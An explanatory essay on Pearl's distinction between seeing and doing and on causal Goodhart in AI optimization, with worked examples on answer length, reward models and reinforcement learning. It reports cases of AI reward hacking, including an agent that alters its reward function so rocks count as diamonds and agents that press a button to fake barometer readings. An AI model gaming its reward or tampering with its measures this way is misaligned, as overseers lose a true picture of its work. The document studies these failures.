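# Pearl's distinction between seeing and doing, and causal Goodhart in AI optimization

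## What is the difference between seeing and doing?

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of a goal, the thing they actually want. A company that trains a chatbot wants useful answers. It cannot measure usefulness directly at scale, so it uses user ratings, the score of a reward model (a model that imitates human preference judgements), or even something as crude as answer length. Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. It comes from a remark that the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. If M is the proxy and G is the goal, the regularity is that G tends to be high when M is high, and it can break down in more than one way. Scott Garrabrant and David Manheim call the breakdown causal Goodhart when it results from acting on the system rather than selecting among existing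 cases. The reason acting matters rests on the distinction between seeing and doing, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl put into mathematical form.

When M has the value m, the probability of G depends on how M came to have that value. If we only observed M, the probability is P(G | M = m), the share of cases with G among those where M happens to equal m. If we set M ourselves, it is P(G | do(M = m)), the share of all cases that would have G if we made M equal m in every case.

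Ordinary probability theory has a symbol for the probability of one event given that we see another, but none for its probability given that we make the other happen. *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect* (Pearl, 2009), the text of a 1996 lecture, illustrates the difference with wet grass. Wet grass is evidence of rain, so P(Rain | Wet) is high. But if you hose the lawn yourself, the probability that it rained remains P(Rain). Given the rules that wet grass means rain and that breaking a certain bottle wets the grass, programs that lacked this distinction would wrongly infer that breaking the bottle means it rained.

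### The do-operator

Pearl starts with a causal diagram, in which arrows between variables run from cause to effect and following them never leads back to the starting variable. Each variable has a mechanism, a rule that determines its value from its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and from chance factors outside the diagram. The intervention do(X = x) deletes every arrow into X, fixes X at x, and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. We then compute probabilities in the altered diagram as usual.

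The lecture illustrates this with two equations, Y = 2X and Z = Y + 1, which describe a multiplier that feeds an adder. Setting Y to 0 means replacing the first equation with Y = 0, so Z becomes 1 and X is unaffected. The same equations can be rearranged as Y = Z − 1 and X = Y/2, so that Z feeds Y and Y feeds X. The two versions are algebraically equivalent, but in the second, setting Y to 0 makes X equal 0 and doesn't affect Z. The arrows are needed to show which equation to replace, because the algebra alone doesn't determine it.

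Probabilities behave the same way. When no two variables share a common cause outside the diagram, the joint distribution is a product with one factor for each variable given its parents:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(vᵢ | paᵢ)

Setting X removes X's own factor and nothing else. For every combination of values in which X equals x,

P(v₁, …, vₙ | do(X = x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), taken over all variables except X,

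and every other combination gets probability zero. This is the truncated factorization. Often we care about a single outcome Y, and then, for a suitable set of measured variables Z, it reduces to the adjustment formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | x, z) P(z)

The corresponding formula for seeing is P(y | x) = Σz P(y | x, z) P(z | x), which differs only in the last factor. Someone who sees x learns something about z and should weight the values of z accordingly, whereas someone who sets x learns nothing about z and has to keep the weights that z has in the whole population.

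Z is suitable if it meets three conditions. It must block every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X (the back-door criterion), and it must not contain any effect of X. The value x must also occur at every value of z, because otherwise some of the quantities to be averaged can't be computed. *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference with Reflections on Machine Learning* (Pearl, 2018) gives the simplest case, in which gender is the only variable that influences both taking a drug and recovery. The estimate averages the recovery rates of treated men and treated women, weighted by the shares of men and women in the population. Pearl adds that the data in this case can neither confirm nor refute the diagram, so the validity of the estimate depends entirely on the assumptions.

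### A worked example: long answers and useful answers

The numbers that follow are invented. Half of all answers from some chatbot are informative (I). Informative answers are long (L) with probability 0.8, and other answers with probability 0.2. Informative answers are useful (G) with probability 0.9, and others with probability 0.3. Length itself has no effect on usefulness. The diagram therefore has two arrows, I → L and I → G. Informativeness is a common cause of length and usefulness, and length is the proxy. Out of 1,000 answers we should expect this:

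| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Informative | 400, of which 360 useful | 100, of which 90 useful |
| Uninformative | 100, of which 30 useful | 400, of which 120 useful |
| All | 500, of which 390 useful | 500, of which 210 useful |

When we only see length, P(G | long) = 390/500 = 0.78 and P(G | short) = 210/500 = 0.42, so length is a rather good proxy for G.

Now make every answer long. The arrow from I to L goes, the factor for L goes with it, and what remains is P(i) and P(g | i):

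P(G | do(long)) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60

Making every answer short also gives 0.60, since L does not appear in the calculation. The gap of 36 percentage points is gone, although no individual answer has become less useful. It disappeared because 400 short, uninformative answers moved into the long column, so length no longer indicates what an answer contains.

The figure of 0.60 depends as much on the diagram as on the table. Perhaps having room to write is what allows an answer to be informative. The arrow between I and L would then be reversed, and the diagram would read L → I → G. If half the answers are long, and long answers are informative with probability 0.8 and short ones with probability 0.2, the table of 1,000 answers is the same in every cell. But P(G | do(long)) is now 0.78, so asking for longer answers is good advice. (Averaging over I with the adjustment formula would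 be a mistake here, because I is an effect of L.) Collecting more answers of the same kind would never show which diagram is right.

An experiment could distinguish the two diagrams. For each question, a coin flip would decide whether the answer is long or short, and we would compare the two groups. The first diagram predicts 0.60 in both groups, while the second predicts 0.78 in one and 0.42 in the other. According to Pearl's lecture, randomized trials work because the experimenter cuts the arrows into the treatment and assigns it by a coin flip, which nothing else in the system influences.

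Seeing and doing can even lead to opposite conclusions. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) construct a population in which a quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. A drug helps the resistant patients and harms the rest. Physicians prescribe it mainly to people with a certain symptom, which only resistant people show. Of the patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if everyone took the drug, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if no one took it.

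### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. He had set out this scheme by the first edition of his textbook *Causality* (2000), and he and Mackenzie introduced it to general readers as the "ladder of causation" in *The Book of Why* (2018).

Association is the bottom level, with expressions of the form P(y | x). It covers questions such as what a doctor can infer about a disease from a symptom, or how likely a customer who buys toothpaste is to buy floss too.

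Intervention comes next, with expressions of the form P(y | do(x), z), which is the probability of y if we set X to x and then observe z. Pearl and Mackenzie ask what would happen to floss sales if a shop doubled the price of toothpaste. Old sales records are a poor guide even if they include a period at double the price. Perhaps toothpaste was scarce at the time and every other shop had raised its price too, so customers couldn't get it for less elsewhere.

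Counterfactuals are at the top of Pearl's hierarchy. They are written P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was in fact y′. In the drug example, only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug, while about 90% of the untreated patients who survived would have died with it. So the physicians were choosing their patients well, even though giving the drug to everyone would be disastrous. No trial could measure either figure directly, because nobody can go back and treat a patient who has already gone untreated.

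Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one level of the causal hierarchy almost never settle all the questions at the next, a result called the causal hierarchy theorem. Here "almost never" means that if a fully specified causal model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution over such models, the probability is zero that its data at one level settle every question at the next. Between the first two levels there are no exceptions, because for every model there is another with the same observational probabilities but a different result for some intervention.

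In one of their constructions, the records show treatment and recovery behaving like two independent fair coin flips. More than one model would produce these same records. In the obvious one, treatment does nothing, and P(recovery | do(treatment)) is 1/2. In another, treatment would rescue a quarter of all patients, but those patients never take it when left to themselves, so P(recovery | do(treatment)) is 3/4.

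Bareinboim and colleagues warn in a footnote against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result. It guarantees only that some higher-level questions stay open when no causal assumptions are added to the data. With such assumptions, one can sometimes work out the effect of an action from observations alone, without an experiment. Pearl's lecture illustrates this with the old dispute over smoking, in which sceptics suggested that an unknown gene might cause both a craving for nicotine and lung cancer. Records of smoking and cancer alone fit both this explanation and the one in which smoking causes cancer. But if smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, and the gene influences tar only through smoking, then adding measurements of tar to those records is enough to compute P(cancer | do(smoke)), even though the gene is still unobserved.

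### What follows for systems that learn from data

Pearl concludes in *The Seven Tools* that a system that learns only by fitting observations cannot work out the effects of new actions, however much data it has. Changing what the system optimizes does not help if the new objective is still a property of the observed data. Pearl and Mackenzie accordingly put the deep learning of their day on the lowest rung, and mention AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, alongside it. AlphaGo is an awkward example because it improved in large part by playing against itself, which is a way of acting and seeing what happens. Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) on the second rung.

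Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, is more careful about this. Can a reinforcement learner predict the effects of interventions as well as a causal model can? Pearl's answer is a qualified yes. The learner finds out the consequences of the actions it tried in training, and only of those. To get from tried actions to untried ones it needs causal assumptions. Pearl gives a diagram in which experiments on one variable, Z, are enough to compute the effect of setting another, X:

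P(y | do(x)) = P(y, x | do(z)) / P(x | do(z))

No algorithm could do it in a slightly different diagram, and a learner without a diagram cannot tell which situation it is in. Pearl (2023), in *Causal Inference (CI)*, still doubted that data-fitting methods could ever acquire causal abilities by themselves. In a 2020 talk, Pearl proposed a hybrid that supplements data with prior knowledge about how the world works.

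The claim is best read as a conditional. If a system has only passive observations and no causal assumptions, it provably cannot answer some questions about actions. Whether a particular system meets that condition is an empirical question, and the answer has probably changed since 2018. A language model has more than passive observations, because it trains on text full of experimental reports and explicit causal claims, and it often goes on to reinforcement learning, where its outputs affect its reward.

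### Does it matter how x is set?

The operator do(x) fixes a value without specifying how. Some epidemiologists and philosophers think this leaves the quantity undefined. The standard example is obesity, for which *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* reports the argument of the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman.

This argument starts from the fact that people can reach a body mass index of 20 by different methods, such as exercise or liposuction, which may affect mortality differently. "The effect of a body mass index of 20" therefore has no single value until someone specifies the method. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* states the resulting rule that a variable is fit for studying its effect on an outcome only if there are well-defined interventions on it with respect to that outcome. It counts the philosopher James Woodward among those who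 adopt the rule. Yet Woodward (2003), in *Critical Notice*, called *Causality* a wonderful book and singled out its interventionist treatment of causation as of special interest to philosophers.

Pearl replies in *On the Interpretation of do(x)* that do(x) describes an ideal intervention, one that sets X and has no side effects on the outcome. Such an intervention may be impossible to carry out, but its effect still limits what real interventions can achieve through X. In a linear chain where a diet changes cholesterol with strength a and cholesterol changes life expectancy with strength b, the diet's effect on life expectancy is the product ab. If b is zero, no diet that works only through cholesterol will lengthen anyone's life. Any effect beyond ab must come from the diet's side effects. For some causal diagrams, researchers can also test a claim about do(x) indirectly, by randomizing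 the diet and comparing the result with the diagram's prediction.

This seems a good answer to the charge that do(x) is meaningless. It is less help to someone who has to pick a diet, because real interventions have side effects that the notation leaves out. The chatbot example has the same gap. There, do(long) only adds padding, but a real instruction to write more might also make some answers informative. If it did so for one in five uninformative answers, 60% of answers would be informative, and the share of useful ones would be 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.66. On Pearl's reading, the extra 0.06 is a side effect of the instruction, and the effect of length is still zero. Hernán and Taubman would presumably say that "making answers longer" was never a single intervention. On either view, anyone who plans to intervene on a proxy needs to know what else the intervention will change.

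## What is causal Goodhart, and how does it differ from other proxy failures?

Garrabrant (2017), in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, introduced causal Goodhart as one of four ways a proxy can fail. It arises when the proxy and the goal correlate but the proxy doesn't cause the goal, either because the goal causes the proxy or because a third factor causes both. Someone who raises the proxy without changing what causes it will then fail to raise the goal. Garrabrant's example is a person who wants to be taller, notices that height correlates with basketball skill, and takes up basketball. Height is the goal and skill is the proxy, and practice improves the person's skill without making them taller.

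The basketball examples for the other three kinds swap the roles and treat height as a proxy for skill. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high proxy value also selects for whatever separates the proxy from the goal, so a random seven-footer is probably worse than the best player, whose height Garrabrant gives as 6′3″. In extremal Goodhart, very high proxy values occur under unusual conditions where the old correlation no longer holds. For example, Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk. In adversarial Goodhart, relying on a proxy gives other people a reason to game it, as when aspiring professional players lie about their height.

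### The failure in Pearl's notation

Suppose that M and G correlate when we only watch, so that the average value of G, written E[G | M = m], rises with m. Causal Goodhart occurs when some action a has these two effects:

E[M | do(a)] > E[M], but E[G | do(a)] ≤ E[G]

In causal Goodhart, the action raises the proxy without raising the goal. The formula has do(a) rather than do(M = m) because people seldom set a proxy directly. They change something that affects it. *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* (Krakovna and Kumar, 2019) draws this as G → M ← W, where W is another cause of the proxy. In the paper's example, an AI agent is supposed to deliver diamonds to a goal area. It alters its reward function so that rocks count too, which raises its reward without delivering any more diamonds.

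A small equation shows how far observation can mislead here. Let M = G + W, with G and W independent and normally distributed. If one case has a proxy value one point above another's, we should expect its goal to be higher by

Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(W))

which is half a point if the two variances are equal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use this fraction to model regressional Goodhart: whoever picks a case for its high proxy gets a higher goal too, but less of it than the proxy suggests. Now suppose that we raise W by one point ourselves. M rises by one point and G by nothing. Had we raised G instead, both would have risen by a full point. The half point that we saw is an average of these two results, weighted by how much of the natural variation in M comes from each source, and there is no reason for any particular action to deliver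 the average.

An action can also be worse than doing nothing. In clinical trials, a surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for the outcome doctors care about. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug for ventricular arrhythmias, which are heartbeat disturbances associated with cardiac death. The drug reduced arrhythmias and was approved, but later trials linked it to a significantly higher risk of cardiac death. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. In the notation above, it occurs when E[G | do(a)] is lower than E[G].

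### Three places to intervene

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides causal Goodhart into three cases, according to where the "regulator" (their word for whoever is optimizing) intervenes. They write of intervening "in the causal sense" but do not use the do-operator or cite Pearl. Their cases are still easy to translate into Pearl's notation, because each is a small causal diagram in which the regulator sets the value of one variable.

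**Shared cause.** The diagram is G ← X → M, and the regulator sets X. Both arrows out of X survive, so the goal and the proxy both respond:

P(g, m | do(x)) = P(g | x) P(m | x)

But X no longer varies, and M was informative about G because X varied. M and G now each vary only by chance. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of two tests on which the same students tend to do well. If a teacher trains test-taking skills in general, this changes one of the traits behind both scores, and the scores will probably correlate less than before.

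**Intermediary.** Here the diagram is G → X → M, and setting X deletes the arrow from G:

P(g, m | do(x)) = P(g) P(m | x)

In causal Goodhart, an intervention changes the proxy without changing the goal. Garrabrant's original post describes what looks like an example, though Garrabrant is unsure whether it is a real one. A person avoids the doctor because not hearing about an illness is a proxy for being healthy. Health affects the diagnosis, and the diagnosis affects what the patient hears. Cancelling the appointment prevents the diagnosis, so the patient doesn't hear about an illness but is no healthier.

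In **metric manipulation**, the regulator sets M itself. If M has no effect on G, then P(g | do(m)) = P(g), whatever the diagram looked like before the intervention. For example, a teacher who changes students' grades doesn't change how much they have learned. If the teacher changes only a few grades, the grades keep some of their value as a measure of learning.

### When the goal improves anyway

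The shared-cause case doesn't fit Garrabrant's original definition, as the chatbot example makes clear, in which informativeness is the common cause of length and usefulness. Three ways of trying to improve on the original 60% of useful answers give very different results:

| | Share long | Share useful | Useful among long answers | Useful among short answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
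| Keep only the long answers | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.78 | none left |
| Lengthen every answer | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | none left |
| Make every answer informative | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Lengthening every answer is causal Goodhart in Garrabrant's sense because the proxy doubles while the goal stays the same. Making every answer informative is the best option by far, but it also intervenes on a shared cause of length and usefulness, so it has a causal Goodhart effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense. Of 1,000 answers, 800 are now long. Since 90% of both the long answers (720 of 800) and the short ones (180 of 200) are useful, length no longer predicts usefulness.

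Garrabrant's post is about whether the goal fails to rise with the proxy, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant's later paper defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between the two. These are different properties of an action. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that intervening on a shared cause need not leave anyone worse off, but they worry about what happens when the proxy is still used afterwards. For example, if a company has made all its answers informative and still filters them by length, it will throw away 200 answers that are as good as the rest. The loss of information therefore matters only to someone who keeps using the proxy to make decisions.

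The same ambiguity explains a disagreement about whether causal Goodhart involves a mistake. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that it requires neither uncertainty nor a wrong understanding of the relationships. Their example is a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills. Windmills affect the wind, so enough of them in one area can invalidate the model. Yet in the companion post *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018), Manheim calls causal Goodhart "always a mistake of understanding". These statements can both be true if the first is about the model's failure and the second is about a bad decision based on the model. A planner who foresees the windmills' whole effect will still find that the old wind-speed model has stopped working, but won't build too many windmills because of it.

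In *goodhart typology via structure function and randomness*, Mateusz goes further and traces every Goodhart problem to a misunderstanding of causal relationships. On this view, a Goodhart failure occurs only when the result disappoints us and we then see that we should have acted differently. Mateusz also notes that, strictly speaking, setting the variables in a causal diagram can't change the diagram. It only seems to if the diagram left something out. A diagram with an arrow from the number of windmills to the wind speed would have predicted the drop.

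Manheim's post has an example that works the same way. A government kills birds because they eat crops, without considering that they also eat pests. Manheim describes the killing as changing the causal structure. In Pearl's framework, the arrow from birds to pests already existed, but the government's diagram lacked it. This description seems more useful because it identifies what the government needed to find out.

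### Selection as a test and a remedy

Garrabrant distinguishes causal Goodhart from the other three kinds by whether the problem goes away when we sample cases that already have a high proxy value instead of raising the value ourselves. In the table, we end up with only long answers whether we select the long ones or lengthen every answer, but only selection raises the share of useful answers, because it leaves every arrow in the diagram in place.

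We can also use this test to avoid causal Goodhart, by choosing among existing options wherever possible. Suppose we want an algorithm that performs well on random inputs, and we pick the one that scores best on some test inputs. Picking it doesn't change how well it performs, so causal Goodhart cannot arise. Where we have to change the proxy, Garrabrant suggests inferring the causal structure by statistical methods and checking beforehand that the proxy causes the goal. Manheim doubts that we can do this well, even with randomized trials, unless we test every combination of the factors involved.

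Selection can only pick from the answers already in the pool, so filtering by length cannot take the chatbot past 0.78, whereas improving the answers themselves would take it to 0.90. Filtering also discards half the answers, including 210 useful ones.

It also does nothing about regressional or extremal Goodhart, which Krakovna and Kumar regard as characteristic of selection, whereas they regard causal Goodhart as characteristic of control. If M = G + W and both G and W are normally distributed, picking higher values of M still raises the expected value of G. This does not hold for every distribution. Whether it holds depends on how thick the tail of the discrepancy W is compared with the tail of the goal G, according to the survey of earlier work in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025).

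### Selection among similar candidates

Gao and colleagues apply causal Goodhart in a way that Garrabrant's test would seem to forbid. They studied reward models using two optimization methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This is pure selection, because no answer changes. Yet Gao and colleagues describe causal Goodhart as "a generalization of regressional Goodhart" and use answer length as an example. If informativeness makes answers both longer and better, a reward model may learn to favour length, and then "when we select against the proxy we get longer answers" that are no better.

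With the numbers above, selecting on length does help when the pool mixes informative and uninformative answers. If we draw two answers at random and keep the longer one, breaking ties with a coin toss, the chance of getting a useful answer rises from 0.60 to 0.69. With more draws, it approaches 0.78. Selecting on length gains nothing only if the candidates are equally informative. The chance is then 0.90 if all are informative and 0.30 if none are, whichever answer we keep.

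That condition may often hold, at least roughly. The n candidates come from the same model and answer the same question, and the model may have the relevant facts in every attempt or in none. Length could then predict quality well across questions but be useless for choosing among answers to the same question. Manheim and Garrabrant consider almost the same situation, selection while the shared cause stays fixed, and say that it resembles extremal Goodhart. So one failure has two labels, and by Garrabrant's test it shouldn't be causal at all. It seems more useful to ask whether the common cause varies among the candidates than to settle on a name.

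The remark about generalization is still partly right. In M = G + W, the noise W is a cause of the proxy that is unrelated to the goal, and padding is another such cause. Selecting for high M produces regressional Goodhart through W, while intervening to raise W produces causal Goodhart. Gao and colleagues expected the two to behave similarly in their experiments, so we can't easily use their curves of proxy and goal scores to distinguish them.

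In the length example, the reward model learned a correlation but not its source. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, conclude that this kind of learning leads to misalignment between proxy and goal. They distinguish three causal structures: the classic confounding factor, a new one they call "mirror confounding", and a cascading structure adapted from earlier work. Each contains the goal, the proxy and any hidden variables needed, as well as the covariates (the input variables from which the model learns), which Manheim and Garrabrant's diagrams do not include.

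### A proxy that causes the goal

Garrabrant's advice to check that the proxy causes the goal would not have helped the planners in Wentworth's *Constructing Goodhart*. In the old story, Soviet planners judged factories by the number of nails they made and got huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The number of nails does cause economic value, but so do their size and strength, which the planners ignored.

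Whether the number of nails is a good proxy depends on which action the factory takes. Adding machines changes only the number of nails, so the number is a good proxy for decisions about machines. A smaller mould produces more nails, which adds value along one path, but it also makes each nail smaller, which reduces value along another. Wentworth concludes that a proxy is safe if it is a bottleneck, meaning that every path from the available actions to the goal runs through it.

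Optimizing a proxy that isn't a bottleneck may not do harm straight away. If the factory started with a randomly chosen mould, its nails would be as likely to be too big as too small, and pushing for more nails might also make them more useful. Wentworth argues that real factories rarely start at random. People readily agree to changes that improve one thing without making another worse, so those changes have usually been made already, and getting more nails then means getting less of something else. Even then, the value of the output can rise for a while, such as when the factory had been making nails to an unnecessarily high standard.

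A formal model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which Neth discusses in *Against Proxy Optimization*, supports part of this. In the model, the goal depends on several features, the proxy depends on only some of them, and all of them draw on a limited budget. If maximizing the proxy converges, every feature the proxy leaves out ends at its lowest possible value. Neth points out that this does not yet prove harm. Suppose the goal is x + y and the proxy is x, where x and y cannot be negative and the budget requires 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximizing the proxy leads to y = 0 and x ≈ 4.25. The goal then falls from 6 to about 4.25 if the starting point was x = y = 3, but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if it was x = y = 2.

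The nail factory satisfies the two inequalities for causal Goodhart once the moulds get small enough, because the action raises M and lowers G. It doesn't satisfy Garrabrant's definition, which requires a non-causal correlation. The inequalities seem the better guide, because an action can affect the goal in other ways even when the proxy has a causal effect on it.

Medical statistics draws similar distinctions. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging whether a surrogate might mislead. One is whether the treatment might harm the outcome by a path that bypasses the surrogate, as in the nail factory example. Another is whether confounding might explain the association between surrogate and outcome, as in the length example. The remaining question is whether the treatment might affect the surrogate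 in different people from those in whom the surrogate affects the outcome. A chatbot could fail in this last way if longer answers were more useful only for complicated questions, and an instruction to write more lengthened only the answers to simple ones. The instruction would increase length, and length would increase usefulness on average, but the instruction would not make the answers more useful.

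### When someone else intervenes

The boundary between causal and adversarial Goodhart is the least clear. In the story of the cobra effect, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant classify the story as adversarial Goodhart because the breeders had goals of their own. They also describe the mechanism as "a form of causal Goodhart using metric manipulation", because the breeders found another cause of the metric and increased it. The teacher who changes grades is an example of causal Goodhart if the teacher is the one optimizing, and of adversarial Goodhart if the teacher works for someone else who is, though the causal diagram is the same in both cases.

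*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the taxonomy defines the adversarial kind in terms of agents but the regressional and extremal kinds statistically, which makes it hard to show that the categories exclude one another or cover every case. Manheim replied that every multi-agent failure is fundamentally a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. Krakovna and Kumar likewise observe that an adversary can exploit any gap between proxy and goal, including the gaps behind the other three kinds. A single failure can therefore be both adversarial and causal, because "adversarial" describes who exploits the proxy and why, while "causal" describes how the proxy diverges from the goal.

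## Do AI systems fail in this way?

Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example of causal Goodhart when writing *Goodhart Taxonomy* in 2017. Garrabrant thought that most AI systems did not act in environments where it would be a problem, and that those that did could easily avoid it. A few months later, Manheim was more worried, and predicted in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* that causal mistakes would appear when people fully deployed AI systems, not in limited tests beforehand. The people who build a system usually use their own causal knowledge to decide which actions it can take. Test environments also tend to be simple enough that their causal structure is easy to infer. Neither protection remains once a system can act freely in a complicated world.

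To check these expectations, we need to know whose mistake to look for, because either the agent or its designer can make it. Suppose a chatbot is rewarded for useful answers, and its long answers tend to earn more reward. If it starts padding its short answers because of this pattern, it has mistaken seeing for doing, and the padding doesn't raise its reward. The designer makes the same mistake by noticing that long answers tend to be useful and then rewarding length. In that case, the chatbot correctly learns that padding raises its reward.

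R is the agent's reward. The agent's error is to rely on E[R | M = m] when it needs E[R | do(a)]. The designer's error is to use E[G | M = m] as a guide to E[G | do(a)], even though the agent is right about E[M | do(a)]. Training should help correct the agent's error if the agent can see the results of its own actions, since it may then discover that padding its answers earns no reward. But training should make the effects of the designer's error worse, because an agent whose designer rewards padding will get better at it the longer it trains.

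### The dog and the barometer

*Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2020) describes a small test of the agent's error. The agent is a dog that wants to go for a walk. In each round, the air pressure is high or low with equal probability. After high pressure the next round is sunny with probability 0.9, and after low pressure it is rainy with probability 0.9. The dog can't see the pressure, but it can see a barometer that is right 90% of the time. It can wait, go out with a coat, go out without one, or press a button that makes the barometer read high in the next round. Going out ends the episode. The dog's reward is 8 for walking in the sun without a coat, 4 for walking in the rain with one, −8 for wearing the wrong clothes in either weather, and −1 each time it waits or presses the button.

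Ashton classifies this as metric manipulation, the case in which the regulator sets the proxy itself. A high reading is good evidence of sun, but only if the dog has left the barometer alone:

P(sun | high reading) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

P(sun | do(high reading)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50

Going out without a coat is therefore worth 8 × 0.82 − 8 × 0.18 = 5.12 after a genuine high reading, and 8 × 0.5 − 8 × 0.5 = 0 after a press. By comparison, a dog that sees a low reading and simply puts its coat on can expect 4 × 0.82 − 8 × 0.18 = 1.84. Averaging over the first reading gives the expected total reward for three simple strategies:

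| What the dog does when the reading is low | Expected reward | Mean reward in Ashton's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for a high reading, then goes out without a coat | 4.12 | 4.15 (A2C) |
| Goes out with a coat | 3.48 | not learned |
| Presses the button, then goes out without a coat | 2.06 | 2.05 (DQN) |

Ashton trained two standard reinforcement learning algorithms on the problem, ten times each. DQN learns from a stored pool of past experience, much of it collected under older policies (rules for choosing actions). A2C learns only from what its current policy does. All ten DQN dogs pressed the button, and all ten A2C dogs waited. When Ashton let the dogs see the pressure, which was otherwise hidden, every DQN run found the best strategy. In another version, the pressure had a 75% chance of staying the same from one round to the next. DQN again pressed the button in all ten runs and averaged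 0.87, while A2C averaged 3.58.

Ashton suggests that DQN went wrong because its pool mixed genuine high readings with ones the dog had produced, without distinguishing them. A2C could avoid this because its experience always came from the policy it was trying to improve. A simpler reason may be that DQN values an action by its immediate reward plus the value of the best action in the next state. For the dog, that state includes the barometer reading but not how the reading came about. Pressing leads to a high reading every time and waiting only half the time, so DQN values pressing above waiting as long as it values high readings above low ones. At the default settings Ashton used, A2C credits an action with the actual rewards over the next few steps, so a wet walk counts against the press that came before it.

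The experiment has an obvious weakness, which is that the dogs had no memory of pressing the button. A person who had just pressed it would be unlikely to treat the reading as evidence about the weather. Ashton concedes that giving the agents their past actions and observations might solve the problem, and that A2C's success might be an artefact of this environment. He replies that real problems almost always contain hidden variables, whose effects can outlast any history we give the agent. That is fair, but the experiment shows only that a well-known algorithm can mistake seeing for doing when it isn't told that it pressed the button, which would correct the mistake. An agent built on a language model usually has a record of what it has just done, so it doesn't have this particular problem.

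Ashton could name only one possible earlier case in AI research. Ha and Schmidhuber had trained an agent to play the computer game Doom inside a model of the game that the agent had learned. The agent sometimes found strategies that worked in the model but failed in the actual game.

### Learning from one's own actions

Garrabrant's optimism has some theoretical support. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, argue that an agent that learns from its own actions gets causal probabilities without a causal model. Rewards can't cause actions, because they come after them. A hidden common cause could still affect both action and reward, but an agent has access to whatever its own choices are based on. Under these conditions, P(reward | action, state) equals P(reward | do(action), state).

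The equality can fail when an agent learns from someone else's behaviour. Schulte and Poupart give the example of a hockey player whose health affects both whether they shoot and whether the shot goes in. The player knows about an injury and can allow for it. A coach watching from the bench sees shots mostly from healthy players, and so will overestimate what an injured player would gain by shooting. Similarly, a driving system may learn from recordings of people reacting to the brake lights of the car in front. If the recordings leave out the brake lights, the system can't tell why the drivers slowed down.

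Schulte and Poupart's agent chooses using both its current observation and a belief about whatever is hidden. Ashton's dog had only its current observation, so it is not really a counterexample. A dog that remembered pressing the button would know that the reading was uninformative.

But memory doesn't always help, as Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) found in *Bad Habits*. Their agents started at one end of a maze, saw a green or purple signal, and had to reach the goal of the same colour at the other end. The signal appeared only at the start, but the agents could remember it. The agents were trained with PPO, which, like A2C, learns from experience collected with its current policy. Once an agent always took the upper path for green and the lower path for purple, it no longer needed to remember the signal, because its location showed which goal was correct. Suau and colleagues then put ice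 in the middle of the maze, which made the agents slip from one path to the other. Slipping changed an agent's location but not the correct goal, so performance fell sharply because the agents had come to rely on location.

This is a confusion of seeing and doing, based on a correlation that the agent's own policy created. It also suggests that learning from the current policy isn't enough protection. Training didn't correct the habit because it did no harm until the ice appeared, which is the kind of delay that Manheim expected. The failure isn't quite causal Goodhart, though, because the agents never tried to change which goal was correct by changing their location.

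The agent's error therefore seems most likely when an agent learns from data that others produced. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes hidden common causes as a problem for nearly all data of this kind, from robot demonstrations to human feedback. Designers also use human feedback to build rewards.

### How a reward model learns from preferences

To train a reward model, a company collects prompts, two responses to each prompt, and a label that records which response a person preferred. The usual assumption is that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that people choose between responses with probability

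P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If two responses have equal scores, people choose each one half the time. If one leads by one point, they choose it 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, they choose it 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, because adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged.

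The reward model then scores responses in place of people. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard objective for the next stage, in which a language model learns to maximise that score minus a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The company moves from seeing to doing at this stage, because it uses a score fitted to existing responses to change which responses the model produces.

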